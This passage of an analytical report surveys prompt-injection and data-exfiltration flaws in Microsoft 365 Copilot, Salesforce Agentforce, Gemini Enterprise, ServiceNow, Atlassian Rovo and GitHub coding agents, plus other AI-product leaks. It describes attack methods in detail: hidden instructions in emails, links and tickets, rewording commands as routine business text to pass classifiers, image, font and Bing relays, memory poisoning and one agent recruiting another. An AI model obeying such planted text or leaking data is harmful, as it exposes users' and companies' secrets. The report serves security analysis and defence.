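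Simple checks would have been reassuring here too, because Copilot stripped ordinary images out of the web pages it wrote and showed those pages as code, which loads nothing. But the filter did not remove fonts, and the browser policy was looser for fonts than for images. The document also contained an instruction for Copilot to switch to the preview, which loaded the font. Rehberger found that the policy varied between Word, Excel, SharePoint and other places where Copilot runs, so a company could not assume that a result from one applied to another.

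Rehberger also made the theft persistent. A user uploaded a biography of Einstein and asked for a summary, which Copilot ended by asking whether it had been helpful. Either answer made Copilot save a hidden instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, whenever the user mentioned a password or code, Copilot sent it to Rehberger's server. Microsoft reported this part fixed in December 2025.

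### SearchLeak

In June 2026 Varonis published *SearchLeak* (CVE-2026-42824), which showed that the link technique from Reprompt also worked in the enterprise product. Copilot's company search accepted a question written into a web address and treated it as an instruction as well as a search. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to stop it. Varonis writes that it was surprised the technique worked in the enterprise product, which was supposed to have more safeguards.

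The question told Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. To stop the browser from loading such images, Microsoft converted Copilot's answer to plain text, but only once the answer was complete. While Copilot was still writing, the browser displayed the unfinished answer and requested the image, which sent out the email's title. A tester looking at the finished answer would have seen harmless text and wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

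The browser policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, so the image address pointed to Bing, which was on the permitted list. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches it for analysis, so it relayed the request to the attacker's server, as the Teams address had done in EchoLeak.

The demonstration stole an email title, and titles often contain security codes. Varonis says the flaw also exposed calendar entries, SharePoint documents, OneDrive files and anything else the user could open through Copilot. Microsoft's 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists the flaw as fully fixed, with no action needed from customers and no known exploitation.

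### The password leak reported in August

On 18 August 2026 Varonis published a third flaw, CoSnitch. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) identifies the affected product as Copilot Personal, and Microsoft's advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, lists "Copilot Web". SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) instead calls it an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that took a password. The password was in an inbox that Varonis used for testing.

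The attack again began with a link containing a question. Such a link now only filled in the question, and the user still had to press Enter, but adding an undocumented setting to the link made the question run immediately. Varonis discovered the setting by asking Copilot why a question could not run automatically and following up on each explanation. Copilot's answers eventually included the setting's name and an assurance that Microsoft had disabled it, but the setting still worked.

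Copilot could then read data from any service the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. In the test it found an email containing a password in plain text, then leaked the password by opening a web address with it encoded inside, as in Reprompt. Varonis also showed that when a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, the page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory that changing the password would not have removed.

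Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft released its patch for Reprompt. Microsoft therefore knew of a second way to run a question from a link when it fixed the first, and it took about eight months to fix CoSnitch. Microsoft's advisory lists no known exploitation, and Varonis found no evidence of any.

### ReLeak

The team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026 and found three more zero-click attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers the findings, which Cato published on 3 December under the name ReLeak. All three began with an email and could reach anything the employee could open through Copilot, but each sent the data out differently:

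- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing passed the request on.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address with the data in it. Microsoft's background software then processed the file and visited the address.
- Copilot ran Python code that sent the data directly, although the environment for running code was meant to have no access to the network.

The researchers used AI agents to write and test the hostile emails. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed the same request when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that the researchers notified Microsoft of the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft released the fixes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

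Another company, Rubrik, had already escaped from the code environment. In a Japanese report on a November 2026 briefing, Head Topics describes a document that, once uploaded, gave an attacker a two-way connection to the victim's Copilot. The victim saw only a harmless answer about the document. Rubrik called the attack ChatMate and reported the flaw behind it in February 2026. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April and paid a $48,000 reward.

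### One unsolved cause or many separate bugs

| Flaw | Attacker's text arrived in | What the victim did | How the data left | From report to full fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | Asked Copilot a question | Image request through Teams | About 4 months |
| Reprompt (consumer) | A link | Clicked on it | Copilot opened a web address | 4½ months |
| CVE-2026-24299 | A document | Used Copilot with it | Font request | 4½ months |
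| CVE-2026-26133 | An email | Asked for a summary, then clicked | Link in the summary | 7 weeks |
| ChatMate | A document | Uploaded it | Escape from the code environment | About 2 months |
| SearchLeak | A link | Clicked on it | Image request through Bing | Not given by Varonis |
| CoSnitch (consumer) | A link | Clicked on it | Copilot opened a web address | About 8 months |
| ReLeak | An email | Made an ordinary request | Bing, file processing or Python code | 4 to 16 weeks |

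One reading is that Microsoft keeps fixing symptoms of a single problem, which is that the model can't reliably tell data from instructions. Willison described EchoLeak in 2025 as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The later cases support this reading. In EchoLeak, CVE-2026-26133 and ReLeak, a blunt instruction failed, but one written like normal office email succeeded. Microsoft had more than a year between the first and last of these reports to improve its classifiers, and the same change of style still worked.

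The flaws also reuse the same routes for sending data out. Rehberger says that he reported a data leak through images in Bing Chat in 2023, and that Microsoft was the first vendor to fix one. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all used image requests again. SearchLeak and ReLeak both sent data through Bing, and Cato reported ReLeak less than three months after Microsoft announced the fix for SearchLeak. According to Rehberger, no fix for prompt injection works every time, so vendors concentrate on the routes out, which software can control.

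These flaws can instead be read as ordinary software bugs in a product that many people examine. Each attack needed a specific mistake, such as a filter that missed one way of writing a link, a check that ran too late or a safeguard that covered only the first request. Varonis notes that two of SearchLeak's three parts are well-known types of web vulnerability, one of them known for over a decade. It also says the attack needed all three parts, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

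Copilot also attracts unusual attention. By mid-2024 more than 10,000 businesses used it, according to Reddy and Gujral, and Microsoft pays researchers for the flaws they find. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. Cloud companies had previously tended not to disclose these flaws. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from more searching and more disclosure. Researchers have found similar flaws in other vendors' products.

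If Copilot's model had perfectly ignored instructions in emails, documents and web pages, EchoLeak, CVE-2026-24299, CVE-2026-26133, ChatMate and ReLeak would all have failed. SearchLeak and the CoSnitch password theft would still have worked, because the attacker's words arrived as the user's own question. In the notation of He and colleagues, those words were part of u, the user's task, which the model is supposed to obey. The first request in Reprompt would also have succeeded, but the later instructions from the attacker's server would have failed.

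These flaws therefore have at least two causes. The link attacks depended on a design choice, running a question from a web address without asking the user, and Microsoft can remove that feature. The email and document attacks share a weakness that nobody knows how to remove completely. Fixing the bugs that let data out in each case was worthwhile, but an attacker who could still steer the model needed only to find another way to get data out.

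ReLeak is evidence that Copilot has more than a few flaws that let data out, because one investigation found three new ones over a year after EchoLeak became public. If there were only a few, new ones should become harder to find as Microsoft fixes the known ones. But AI agents have made such searches much easier, so the number of discoveries could rise even while the number of remaining flaws falls.

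### What case reports leave out

A case report shows that an attack worked at least once, but it seldom gives the number of attempts, and researchers rarely publish failed attacks. Cato's agents may have tried ten emails or ten thousand before Copilot followed one. Readers therefore can't calculate an attack success rate from these reports. The reports show that the whole product could fail, which is consistent with the low rates that the best models achieved in the 2026 benchmarks, because those benchmarks estimate how often a model fails under set conditions.

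The list of named cases is also incomplete. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records an October 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the same 9.3 score as EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisories for CVE-2026-26129 (May 2026) and CVE-2026-26164 have the same title as its advisory for SearchLeak. Such entries often describe the flaw in a single sentence, so an outsider can't tell whether it resembles EchoLeak. Microsoft promises CVEs only for critical cloud flaws, so less serious ones may never appear. The named cases probably overrepresent attacks that make a good story, particularly as Varonis, Permiso, Rubrik and Cato all sell security products.

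Severity scores don't take into account how many companies a flaw exposed or how many attackers tried to exploit it. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Microsoft called SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores are well below EchoLeak's 9.3, although the two attacks could reach much the same data. The scoring formula gives a flaw a lower score if the victim has to click on something.

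It is harder to tell whether anyone used these flaws than the records suggest. The copy of EchoLeak's CVE record in Genevois Informatique's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows "Exploitation: none", but someone added that entry half an hour after the description of the flaw, so it can only have meant that nobody had reported an attack yet. Microsoft's own statements are stronger evidence because it runs the servers and could search their records. In its advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch, however, Microsoft answers only "No", without explaining how it checked.

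Customers could not easily check for themselves. In several of the attacks, the data left through Microsoft's own services, where it looked like normal traffic. According to Microsoft documentation from April 2026 that Rehberger quotes, changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the company's audit log. A customer could not have used that log to find out whether someone had planted an instruction in Copilot's memory.

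Microsoft also credits three people with finding CoSnitch: a Varonis researcher, a Microsoft employee and a third person with no listed employer. Microsoft does not say in the advisory whether they worked separately. If they did, the flaw was not especially hard to find during the eight months before the fix, and a criminal could have found it too.

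## Flaws found in other enterprise products

Researchers have also made assistants from Salesforce, Google, ServiceNow and Atlassian leak company data, and have done the same with several agents that write and review code. They put the attack text in material that these products are meant to read, such as sales enquiry forms or support tickets.

Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents on a company's customer records. In July 2025, Noma Security, a company that protects AI agents, reported a flaw in Agentforce called ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) lists its severity as 9.4 out of 10. In June, Noma had found a flaw called GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of assistants for companies. Noma told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. GeminiJack became public in December.

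ServiceNow's Now Assist uses agents to handle IT support tickets. In late 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described how a ticket could make one agent invoke another. Atlassian's Rovo answers questions using information from Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores internal documents. In 2026, two security companies found separate ways to steal data through Rovo. In April of that year, the researcher Aonan Guan showed that three agents on the code-hosting service GitHub could leak the keys they used to log in to other services.

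| Product | Where the attacker's text came in | Permissions used | How the data left | Vendor's response | Why a normal trial would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | A public web form | The agent's access to customer records | Image request to an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | Restricted outside addresses and recovered the domain | Staff write the sample enquiries |
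| Google Gemini Enterprise | A shared document, email or calendar invitation | The searching employee's | Image request to the attacker's server | Fixed it by November 2025 | Colleagues wrote all the documents |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | A support ticket | Those of the administrator using the agent | Copied into the attacker's own ticket, or emailed | Called the behavior intended and updated its documentation | The agent sorts honest tickets correctly |
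| Atlassian Rovo (link) | A question inside a link | The signed-in user's | Web request to the attacker's server | Fixed it in July 2026 | Testers type their own questions |
| Atlassian Rovo (content) | A file or other content that Rovo reads | The signed-in user's | Sent to an outside server | No confirmed fix | The files are clean, and the answer looks normal even after an attack |
| Three coding agents | Titles, descriptions and comments on GitHub | The code repository's own keys | Comments, logs and code uploads on GitHub | Paid rewards and made limited changes | Colleagues write the test contributions |

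### Web forms and shared documents

Salesforce customers can put a form on their website that turns each enquiry into a sales lead. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of people who fill it in. Noma put instructions for the AI agent in the form's description field, and they took effect only when an employee asked the agent about that lead. Unlike a supplier, someone filling in a web form doesn't risk losing a customer, and can give a false name and try again.

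Like Copilot, Agentforce had a browser policy that blocked images from unapproved sites, but Dataconomy (2025) reports that one of the approved domains had expired. Noma registered it for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*, and could then receive anything the agent put in an image address there. The EchoLeak attackers had needed a Microsoft service to pass their request on, whereas Noma owned a trusted address outright. The approved list may well have been sound when Salesforce wrote it, but it became unsafe when the registration lapsed, without any change to the product.

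The GeminiJack attack did not require a form. SC Media explains that an attacker could send the victim an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, and the attack began when the victim ran a search that found it. Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025) adds that any employee's routine search could trigger the attack. Because the assistant searched with that employee's permissions, the same document could expose far more when a finance director's search found it than when a trainee's did.

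### One agent recruiting another

Costello's attacker had an account on the company's ServiceNow system that could open tickets but not read anyone else's. The attacker wrote a ticket asking for the contents of a confidential ticket and telling any agent that read it to find help if it couldn't do this alone. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the attacker's ticket, a harmless task for an agent that could only read and summarise tickets. A second agent, which could change records, copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

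When a Now Assist agent can't finish a task, a component of the product looks for another agent. That agent must be on the same team, an administrator must have left it "discoverable", and the underlying model must support the feature. AppOmni reports that all of these conditions held by default. Agents published to the same chat channel joined one team automatically, often without anyone at the company noticing.

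An agent's abilities therefore depend on which other agents are on its team. A company could test the categorising agent alone, correctly conclude that it cannot change records, and approve it. If another department later published a record-keeping agent to the same channel, a hostile ticket could reach the new agent through the categorising agent. Hardy's compiler became dangerous when programmers gave it an extra permission, but here nobody would have changed the agent that the company tested.

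The confidential text also never left ServiceNow, so a filter on outside links and images would not have stopped the leak. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes a similar leak in a June 2025 demonstration on Atlassian's systems. A customer's support ticket led an AI tool to put internal data into the same ticket, where the customer could read it. This kind of leak is hard to prevent because a support desk exists partly to send information back to the people who write to it.

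In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account an administrator role, which does not require a way to send data out. The attack succeeded only if someone with high privileges ran an agent on the ticket and the powerful tools worked without a person approving each action.

### Coding agents that hold keys

GitHub can start a program automatically when someone proposes a change to a project's code (a pull request) or reports a problem (an issue). Many projects now use this feature to run AI agents. Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, attacked Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Microsoft owns GitHub, but GitHub Copilot is a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all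 three vendors confirmed the findings.

An attacker who exploits an office assistant gets the access rights of the person using it, but these agents can run when no person is present. According to Guan's own account, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), they use keys that belong to the project. Opening a pull request was enough to start Anthropic's agent. Copilot's agent started only when someone assigned an issue to it, but the attacker's instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so that person could have read all the visible text and seen nothing wrong.

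The attackers needed no server of their own because the agents sent the stolen keys out through GitHub. Anthropic's agent listed the keys among its security findings in a public comment, and Google's agent posted its key in a reply to an issue. GitHub protected Copilot's agent by removing secrets from the commands it ran, scanning its output for secrets, and using a network firewall. Guan got past all three protections, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. The firewall could not block the stolen keys because the agent sent them in an ordinary code upload to GitHub, which it has to be able to make.

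One of GitHub's default settings limits the danger. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub normally withholds secrets from programs started by a pull request from a fork, the separate copy of a project in which outsiders usually work. Projects that have changed this setting to make an agent work are more exposed, and Guan's demonstrations don't show how many projects have done so.

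### Fixes that leave the entry open

By 8 September 2025, Salesforce had begun enforcing a list of trusted URLs for its agents. A spokesperson quoted by Salesforce Ben said the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted URLs. This is a better fix than blocking the one expired domain, because it also covers sites that no researcher has thought of. But the web form still has to accept text from strangers, so a hostile enquiry could try to distort the agent's summary or make it change a record, and the URL list would not prevent either.

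The vendors of the coding agents made narrower changes. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added warnings to its agent's system prompt but did not change the agent's tools. Nasr and colleagues had found similar prompt-based defences easy to defeat. Anthropic removed one tool the attack had used but did not limit the agent to the tools a security review requires. Guan believes a reworded attack would still work against Anthropic's agent, but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

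Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for penetration testing, reported a series of flaws in the default setup that Anthropic provides for running Claude Code on GitHub, trying again after each fix. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says that every patch closed one hole and revealed where to look next. The last attack recovered secrets without contacting an outside server or leaving anything in the logs. Meged doesn't accuse Anthropic of careless work, since its software ran dozens of checks. The problem came from two decisions that each made sense alone. One check approved a command because it looked safe, and a later step published the command's output by default.

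Meged also attacked Google's Gemini CLI, configured with the settings that Google's documentation recommends for projects that handle untrusted text. It did not enforce one of the operator's restrictions when it ran a command, so customers who had followed the documentation were still exposed. In OpenAI's Codex, an attacker could rewrite a file of standing instructions that the agent then followed in every later task. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026) reports that the vendors fixed all five flaws Novee found, three of them in Claude Code, before Novee presented them at the Black Hat conference in August.

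Meged argues that paying a reward for each bypass encourages a vendor to treat the whole problem as fixed when it has fixed only one example. In its advisory, Google gave its own flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and described the fix as an update to the "trust model", which Meged considers more honest. The criticism of rewards seems fair, although they also gave Meged a reason to keep reporting to Anthropic. For a customer, several bypasses at the same point in a product are a sign that the design needs to change, even if the vendor has fixed every one.

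Closing an entry point can also leave a product exposed, as happened at Atlassian. Varonis, which found the Reprompt and SearchLeak flaws in Microsoft's products, discovered that a link could load a question into Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, and run it with the rights of whoever clicked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that the attack used Rovo's browsing agent to send the data out. In the demonstration, the attack extracted a private key stored in Confluence. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July 2026, and the person who reported it confirmed the fix worked.

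By then Atlassian had known for six weeks about another vulnerability. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how hostile text in a file could make Rovo send out Jira tickets and Confluence documents. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May, received a case number two days later, and says that Atlassian did not respond to two further messages. PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News (2026) found no sign of a fix three days later, and Atlassian does not appear to have announced one since.

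PromptArmor also found that the attack worked after an administrator turned off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation. Nobody else has confirmed this, but it is a reason not to rely on that setting. Until Atlassian confirms a fix, a company's main options are to restrict who can use Rovo, which apps it covers and what else it connects to. Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's paid plans. Administrators can block it for a single app, but The Hacker News points out that on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's shared search and chat stay available as long as any of those apps still allows them.

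### Disagreement over what counts as a flaw

ServiceNow told Costello that its agents had behaved as intended. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, the company planned no change to the product but updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello agreed that the behavior was expected and not a bug in the AI, but considered the default settings risky and easy to overlook. AppOmni's report advises customers to require approval before agents use powerful tools, and to divide agents into small teams with only the abilities that one job needs. It does not recommend that ServiceNow turn agent discovery off by default.

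The attacker read a ticket that the company's access rules barred them from reading. Software makers normally call that a vulnerability, whether or not each component followed its own rules. ServiceNow does have a reasonable counterargument. An administrator started the agent, the agent used that administrator's rights, and the customer controlled every relevant setting. Agents also ignored a requirement for supervision only if someone had deliberately changed a default setting.

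Customers can expect a vendor to fix something it calls a flaw, but if the vendor calls it intended, each customer has to find the documentation and change the settings. A new customer who does neither starts with the same exposure that Costello found.

GitHub's position was between these two. It first called Guan's finding a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500. Anthropic rated its own version of the problem critical and paid $100, while Google paid $1,337. The link flaw Varonis found in Rovo earned $6,000 and a rating of P2, the second-highest priority on the scale used by Bugcrowd, which handled the report. A buyer can't use the reward to judge how serious a flaw is.

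Atlassian offers security teams a paper on Rovo that covers permission checks, the separation of each customer's data, and a commitment not to train language models on that data. Either attack on Rovo could succeed even if all of these assurances held, because the victim had permission to open the stolen documents.

PromptArmor called the Rovo attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News objected that the victim had to give Rovo a file and then ask for something. PromptArmor says the hostile text could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connected app, which would make the term more accurate, but its published example used an uploaded file. The term suits GeminiJack better because the employee only had to search as usual.

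### Flaws that get no CVE

The ServiceNow behavior, both Rovo flaws and Guan's three findings have no known CVE. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* listed ForcedLeak's CVE as pending when Noma published the flaw, despite its severity score of 9.4.

The missing CVE entry matters less for Agentforce and Rovo, because the vendor runs the service and can repair it for every customer. It matters more for the coding agents, because a project can choose a particular version and keep it for years. Security teams often find out-of-date software by checking their installed software against the CVE catalogue, and a flaw that isn't listed there triggers no warning. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, quotes Guan as certain that some users were still on a vulnerable version. The vendors hadn't published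 security advisories either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

Vendors do catalogue some flaws in agents. One of the flaws Novee found in Claude Code has a CVE, and so does one that Costello found in ServiceNow. Costello's *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)* describes the ServiceNow flaw as broken authentication that let an attacker hijack agents. Vendors may be more willing to record a failed identity check than a case where a model followed the wrong person's instructions, because a failed identity check is a familiar mistake with an obvious fix, but the sample is too small to be sure.

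Counting CVEs is therefore a poor way to compare the security of products. If a buyer found several entries for Microsoft 365 Copilot and none for Rovo, much of the difference could come from what each company chooses to publish rather than from Rovo being safer.

### Researchers who sell security products

Most of these findings come from companies that sell protection against the problem they found. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent-security business when it announced ForcedLeak. PromptArmor's report on Rovo ends with an offer to monitor the AI in a customer's other software. AppOmni recommends its monitoring product, AgentGuard, throughout its ServiceNow article, and SecurityBrief presented the research alongside AppOmni's new features.

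The vendors' responses support most of these demonstrations. Salesforce and Google fixed what Noma reported. ServiceNow disputed the significance of Costello's result but agreed that its agents work as described. PromptArmor's finding has the least support, because Atlassian has acknowledged receiving the report but has not publicly confirmed the problem.

Claims that go beyond the demonstrations need more caution. On 30 October 2025, Varonis (2025), which had not discovered ForcedLeak, called it "actively exploitable" in poorly protected environments and said that companies using Agentforce with the web form had to act immediately. Salesforce had blocked the route the attack used to send data out more than seven weeks earlier. Guan has written that the same pattern probably affects any agent that reads untrusted text and has access to tools and secrets, including agents that work in chat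 and email. This is a reasonable inference from how the attack works, but Guan tested only three products, all on GitHub.

AppOmni's article is more useful as a guide to ServiceNow settings than as an argument for buying AgentGuard. Its experiment shows that agents with too much freedom can misuse an administrator's rights, and customers can reduce that freedom with controls already in ServiceNow. The article reports no test of how many such attacks AgentGuard would catch or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

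## Data exposed without prompt injection

Almost every attack described so far depended on text that an outsider got a model to read. AI products can also expose data without any such text. An employee can ask an honest question and receive a file not meant for them, and a stranger can break into the website that hosts a chatbot without using the chatbot.

Reports of these cases tend to lead with a very large number. This is usually the amount of data someone could have reached, which may be far more than anyone took.

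### Files that employees could always open

The vendor demonstrated the purchasing assistant on an account that could open 200 files, all offers and contracts the vendor had chosen. A real buyer who has worked at the pump manufacturer for nine years belongs to a dozen staff groups and can open any file that any of those groups can. Suppose this comes to 300,000 files, and that colleagues have shared one in a thousand too widely by mistake. The buyer can then open 300 files that should be private, such as an old salary list or a draft plan to close the company's foundry.

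Without the assistant, the buyer would probably never see the closure plan, because they would have to know it existed and guess which folder it was in. The assistant opens only files the buyer is allowed to open, as advertised, but it searches them for whatever best matches a question. If the buyer asks what the foundry will need next year, the best match among the 200 demonstration files is a delivery schedule. Among 300,000 files it may well be the closure plan, and the assistant will summarise it accurately.

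A larger demonstration would not help much. Even if the vendor had picked the 200 files at random from the buyer's real account, there would be about an 82% chance that they included none of the 300 private ones. The vendor would need about 3,000 random files for a 95% chance of including even one, and someone would still have to ask a question that retrieved it. In daily use, if one question in 100,000 retrieves a private file, 2,000 employees who each ask ten questions a day will find one about once a week.

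A vendor can fairly reply that the company made the mistake and that an ordinary search box could have found the same files. But the assistant makes the mistake more serious, because those files were safe only because nobody knew where to look. The remedy is to correct the permissions before connecting the assistant. A more capable model would not correct them, and it might find the closure plan more often if it understood questions better.

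### Whether an agent keeps a secret

A company might hope the agent will recognise a closure plan as confidential and decline to discuss it. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce tested this judgement in *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark that gives agents simulated customer records and realistic sales and service tasks. In some tasks, the user asks for something the agent should withhold, such as another customer's private details or confidential company knowledge.

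The agents almost never refused requests for confidential information. Adding confidentiality instructions to the prompt helped, but often made the agents worse at their other tasks. Even without those instructions, the leading agents completed only about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange and about 35% of those that needed several.

Those models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the result is a poor estimate of how current models would behave. Injection resistance improved greatly during 2026, but that doesn't show whether current models would still reveal the closure plan, because injection tests measure whether a model obeys the wrong person, and an agent that reveals the plan is obeying its own user.

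Even a very careful model may lack the information it needs about who is allowed to see a file. The head of human resources should receive the closure plan and the buyer should not, although both might type the same question. As with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund, the text alone doesn't determine whether to share the information. If the company has correctly recorded who may see each file, ordinary software can enforce those permissions before the model receives it.

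### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised

Microsoft 365 lets companies do something similar with labels. An employee marks an email as confidential, and a data loss prevention (DLP) policy stops Copilot from using emails with that label. The policy applies even when the person asking is allowed to open the email.

In January 2026 the policy failed for some emails. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that customers raised the problem from 21 January, and quotes Microsoft confirming that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite a DLP policy. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. A company that tested its policy on a labelled email in an inbox would therefore have seen it work.

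The fault was also easy to miss in daily use. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) comes from an administrator whose organisation had the problem but who learned of it from a reader's comment, after Microsoft's fix had arrived. When the administrator asked Copilot about a made-up "Project Bunny", which appeared in a labelled email, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The policy now protected the email's text, but the answer still confirmed that the email existed.

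Microsoft began releasing the fix in early February. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible because Sent and Drafts folders normally contain the user's own writing. There is no sign that an email reached the wrong person.

Intelligibberish objects that this misses the reason for having labels, and the objection has some merit. A company may want to keep its lawyers' correspondence out of an AI system, whoever is asking. Once Copilot has retrieved an email, a prompt injection could also expose it.

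### One customer's data in another's account

Permissions and labels control access within one company. A cloud service also has to keep each customer's data separate, and a new AI feature can break that separation even if the older parts of the service enforce it.

Asana, which makes project management software, released a connector in early May 2025 that let AI products such as ChatGPT and Copilot work with a customer's projects. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. On 4 June, Asana discovered that the connector could show a user information belonging to other companies. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) explains that the connector checked which types of data a user was allowed to see, but did not fully check whose data it was. A user allowed to read tasks might have received another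 customer's tasks.

Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the fault affected about 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana has more than 130,000 paying customers, and only those who had chosen to use the connector were at risk. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana as telling customers that it had no indication that anyone had exploited the fault or looked at another company's information. Asana still asked customers to check what they had received through the connector and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

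That request shows how hard such a leak is to notice. An AI assistant summarises what it retrieves, so a task from another company may look like one more line about a project the reader doesn't know. A single customer's trial would reveal the fault only if someone recognised that some of the data belonged to another company.

Asana also did not notify customers until 12 days after it found the problem. It took the connector offline promptly, but IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status messages, shows that Asana described the interruption as maintenance until 16 June. That day, it first mentioned a bug in those messages and notified customers. The connector came back on 17 June, and customers had to reconnect it themselves.

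### Old flaws around new products

An AI product is also a website with a login page, a database and many addresses that accept requests from other software. Attackers have known how to break into these for decades.

The consulting firm McKinsey built an assistant called Lilli that its staff use to search the firm's research and discuss client work. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security start-up CodeWall, describes how the start-up's AI agent attacked Lilli on 28 February 2026 without a password. The agent found public documentation of more than 200 endpoints, the addresses to which other software sends requests. Twenty-two did not require a login, and one of those recorded users' searches in a database.

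That endpoint was open to SQL injection. The developers had used parameterised queries for the text of each search, but the software pasted the names of the data fields straight into the database command. The agent sent 15 trial requests, learning more about the command from each error message, until the database began to return live data.

CodeWall says this gave its agent access to 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files. CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey had closed all the unprotected endpoints by the next day. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability but said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

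The two accounts can both be true. A query can count the messages in a table without displaying them, and CodeWall says it looked at no more than it needed to establish the scope of the problem. CodeWall does report receiving some live data, including an employee's identifier, but that is not client data. The accounts are harder to reconcile on the files. ig.technology reports McKinsey as saying that the files were stored separately and never at risk, but McKinsey's published statement doesn't include that claim. CodeWall describes the filenames themselves as sensitive.

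The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026) finds the vulnerability credible but the evidence for its claimed scope incomplete. That seems fair, since McKinsey has confirmed the flaw, but the record counts come from CodeWall, which sells security testing.

CodeWall also reports that its agent could write to the database, which contained Lilli's system prompts. An attacker could have changed those prompts, for example to make Lilli put confidential information into its answers. Training a model to resist prompt injection does not prevent this, because the model is supposed to follow its system prompt. Training it to follow its operator more faithfully would make it more likely to obey the altered instructions.

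The hiring chatbot Olivia had simpler problems. Paradox.ai makes Olivia, and about 90% of McDonald's franchisees use it to screen job applicants through a site called McHire. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined it for a few hours in June 2025. They first tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed, apparently because the chatbot could give only preset replies. A buyer who tested McHire only for prompt injection would therefore have missed its problems.

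Carroll and Curry then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff. They entered 123456 as both username and password and became administrators of a test restaurant, which let them view its applications. Each application had a number, and theirs was about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the site returned the contact details of a real applicant to another restaurant. The software had checked that they were logged in, but not that they were allowed to see the record. Security researchers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

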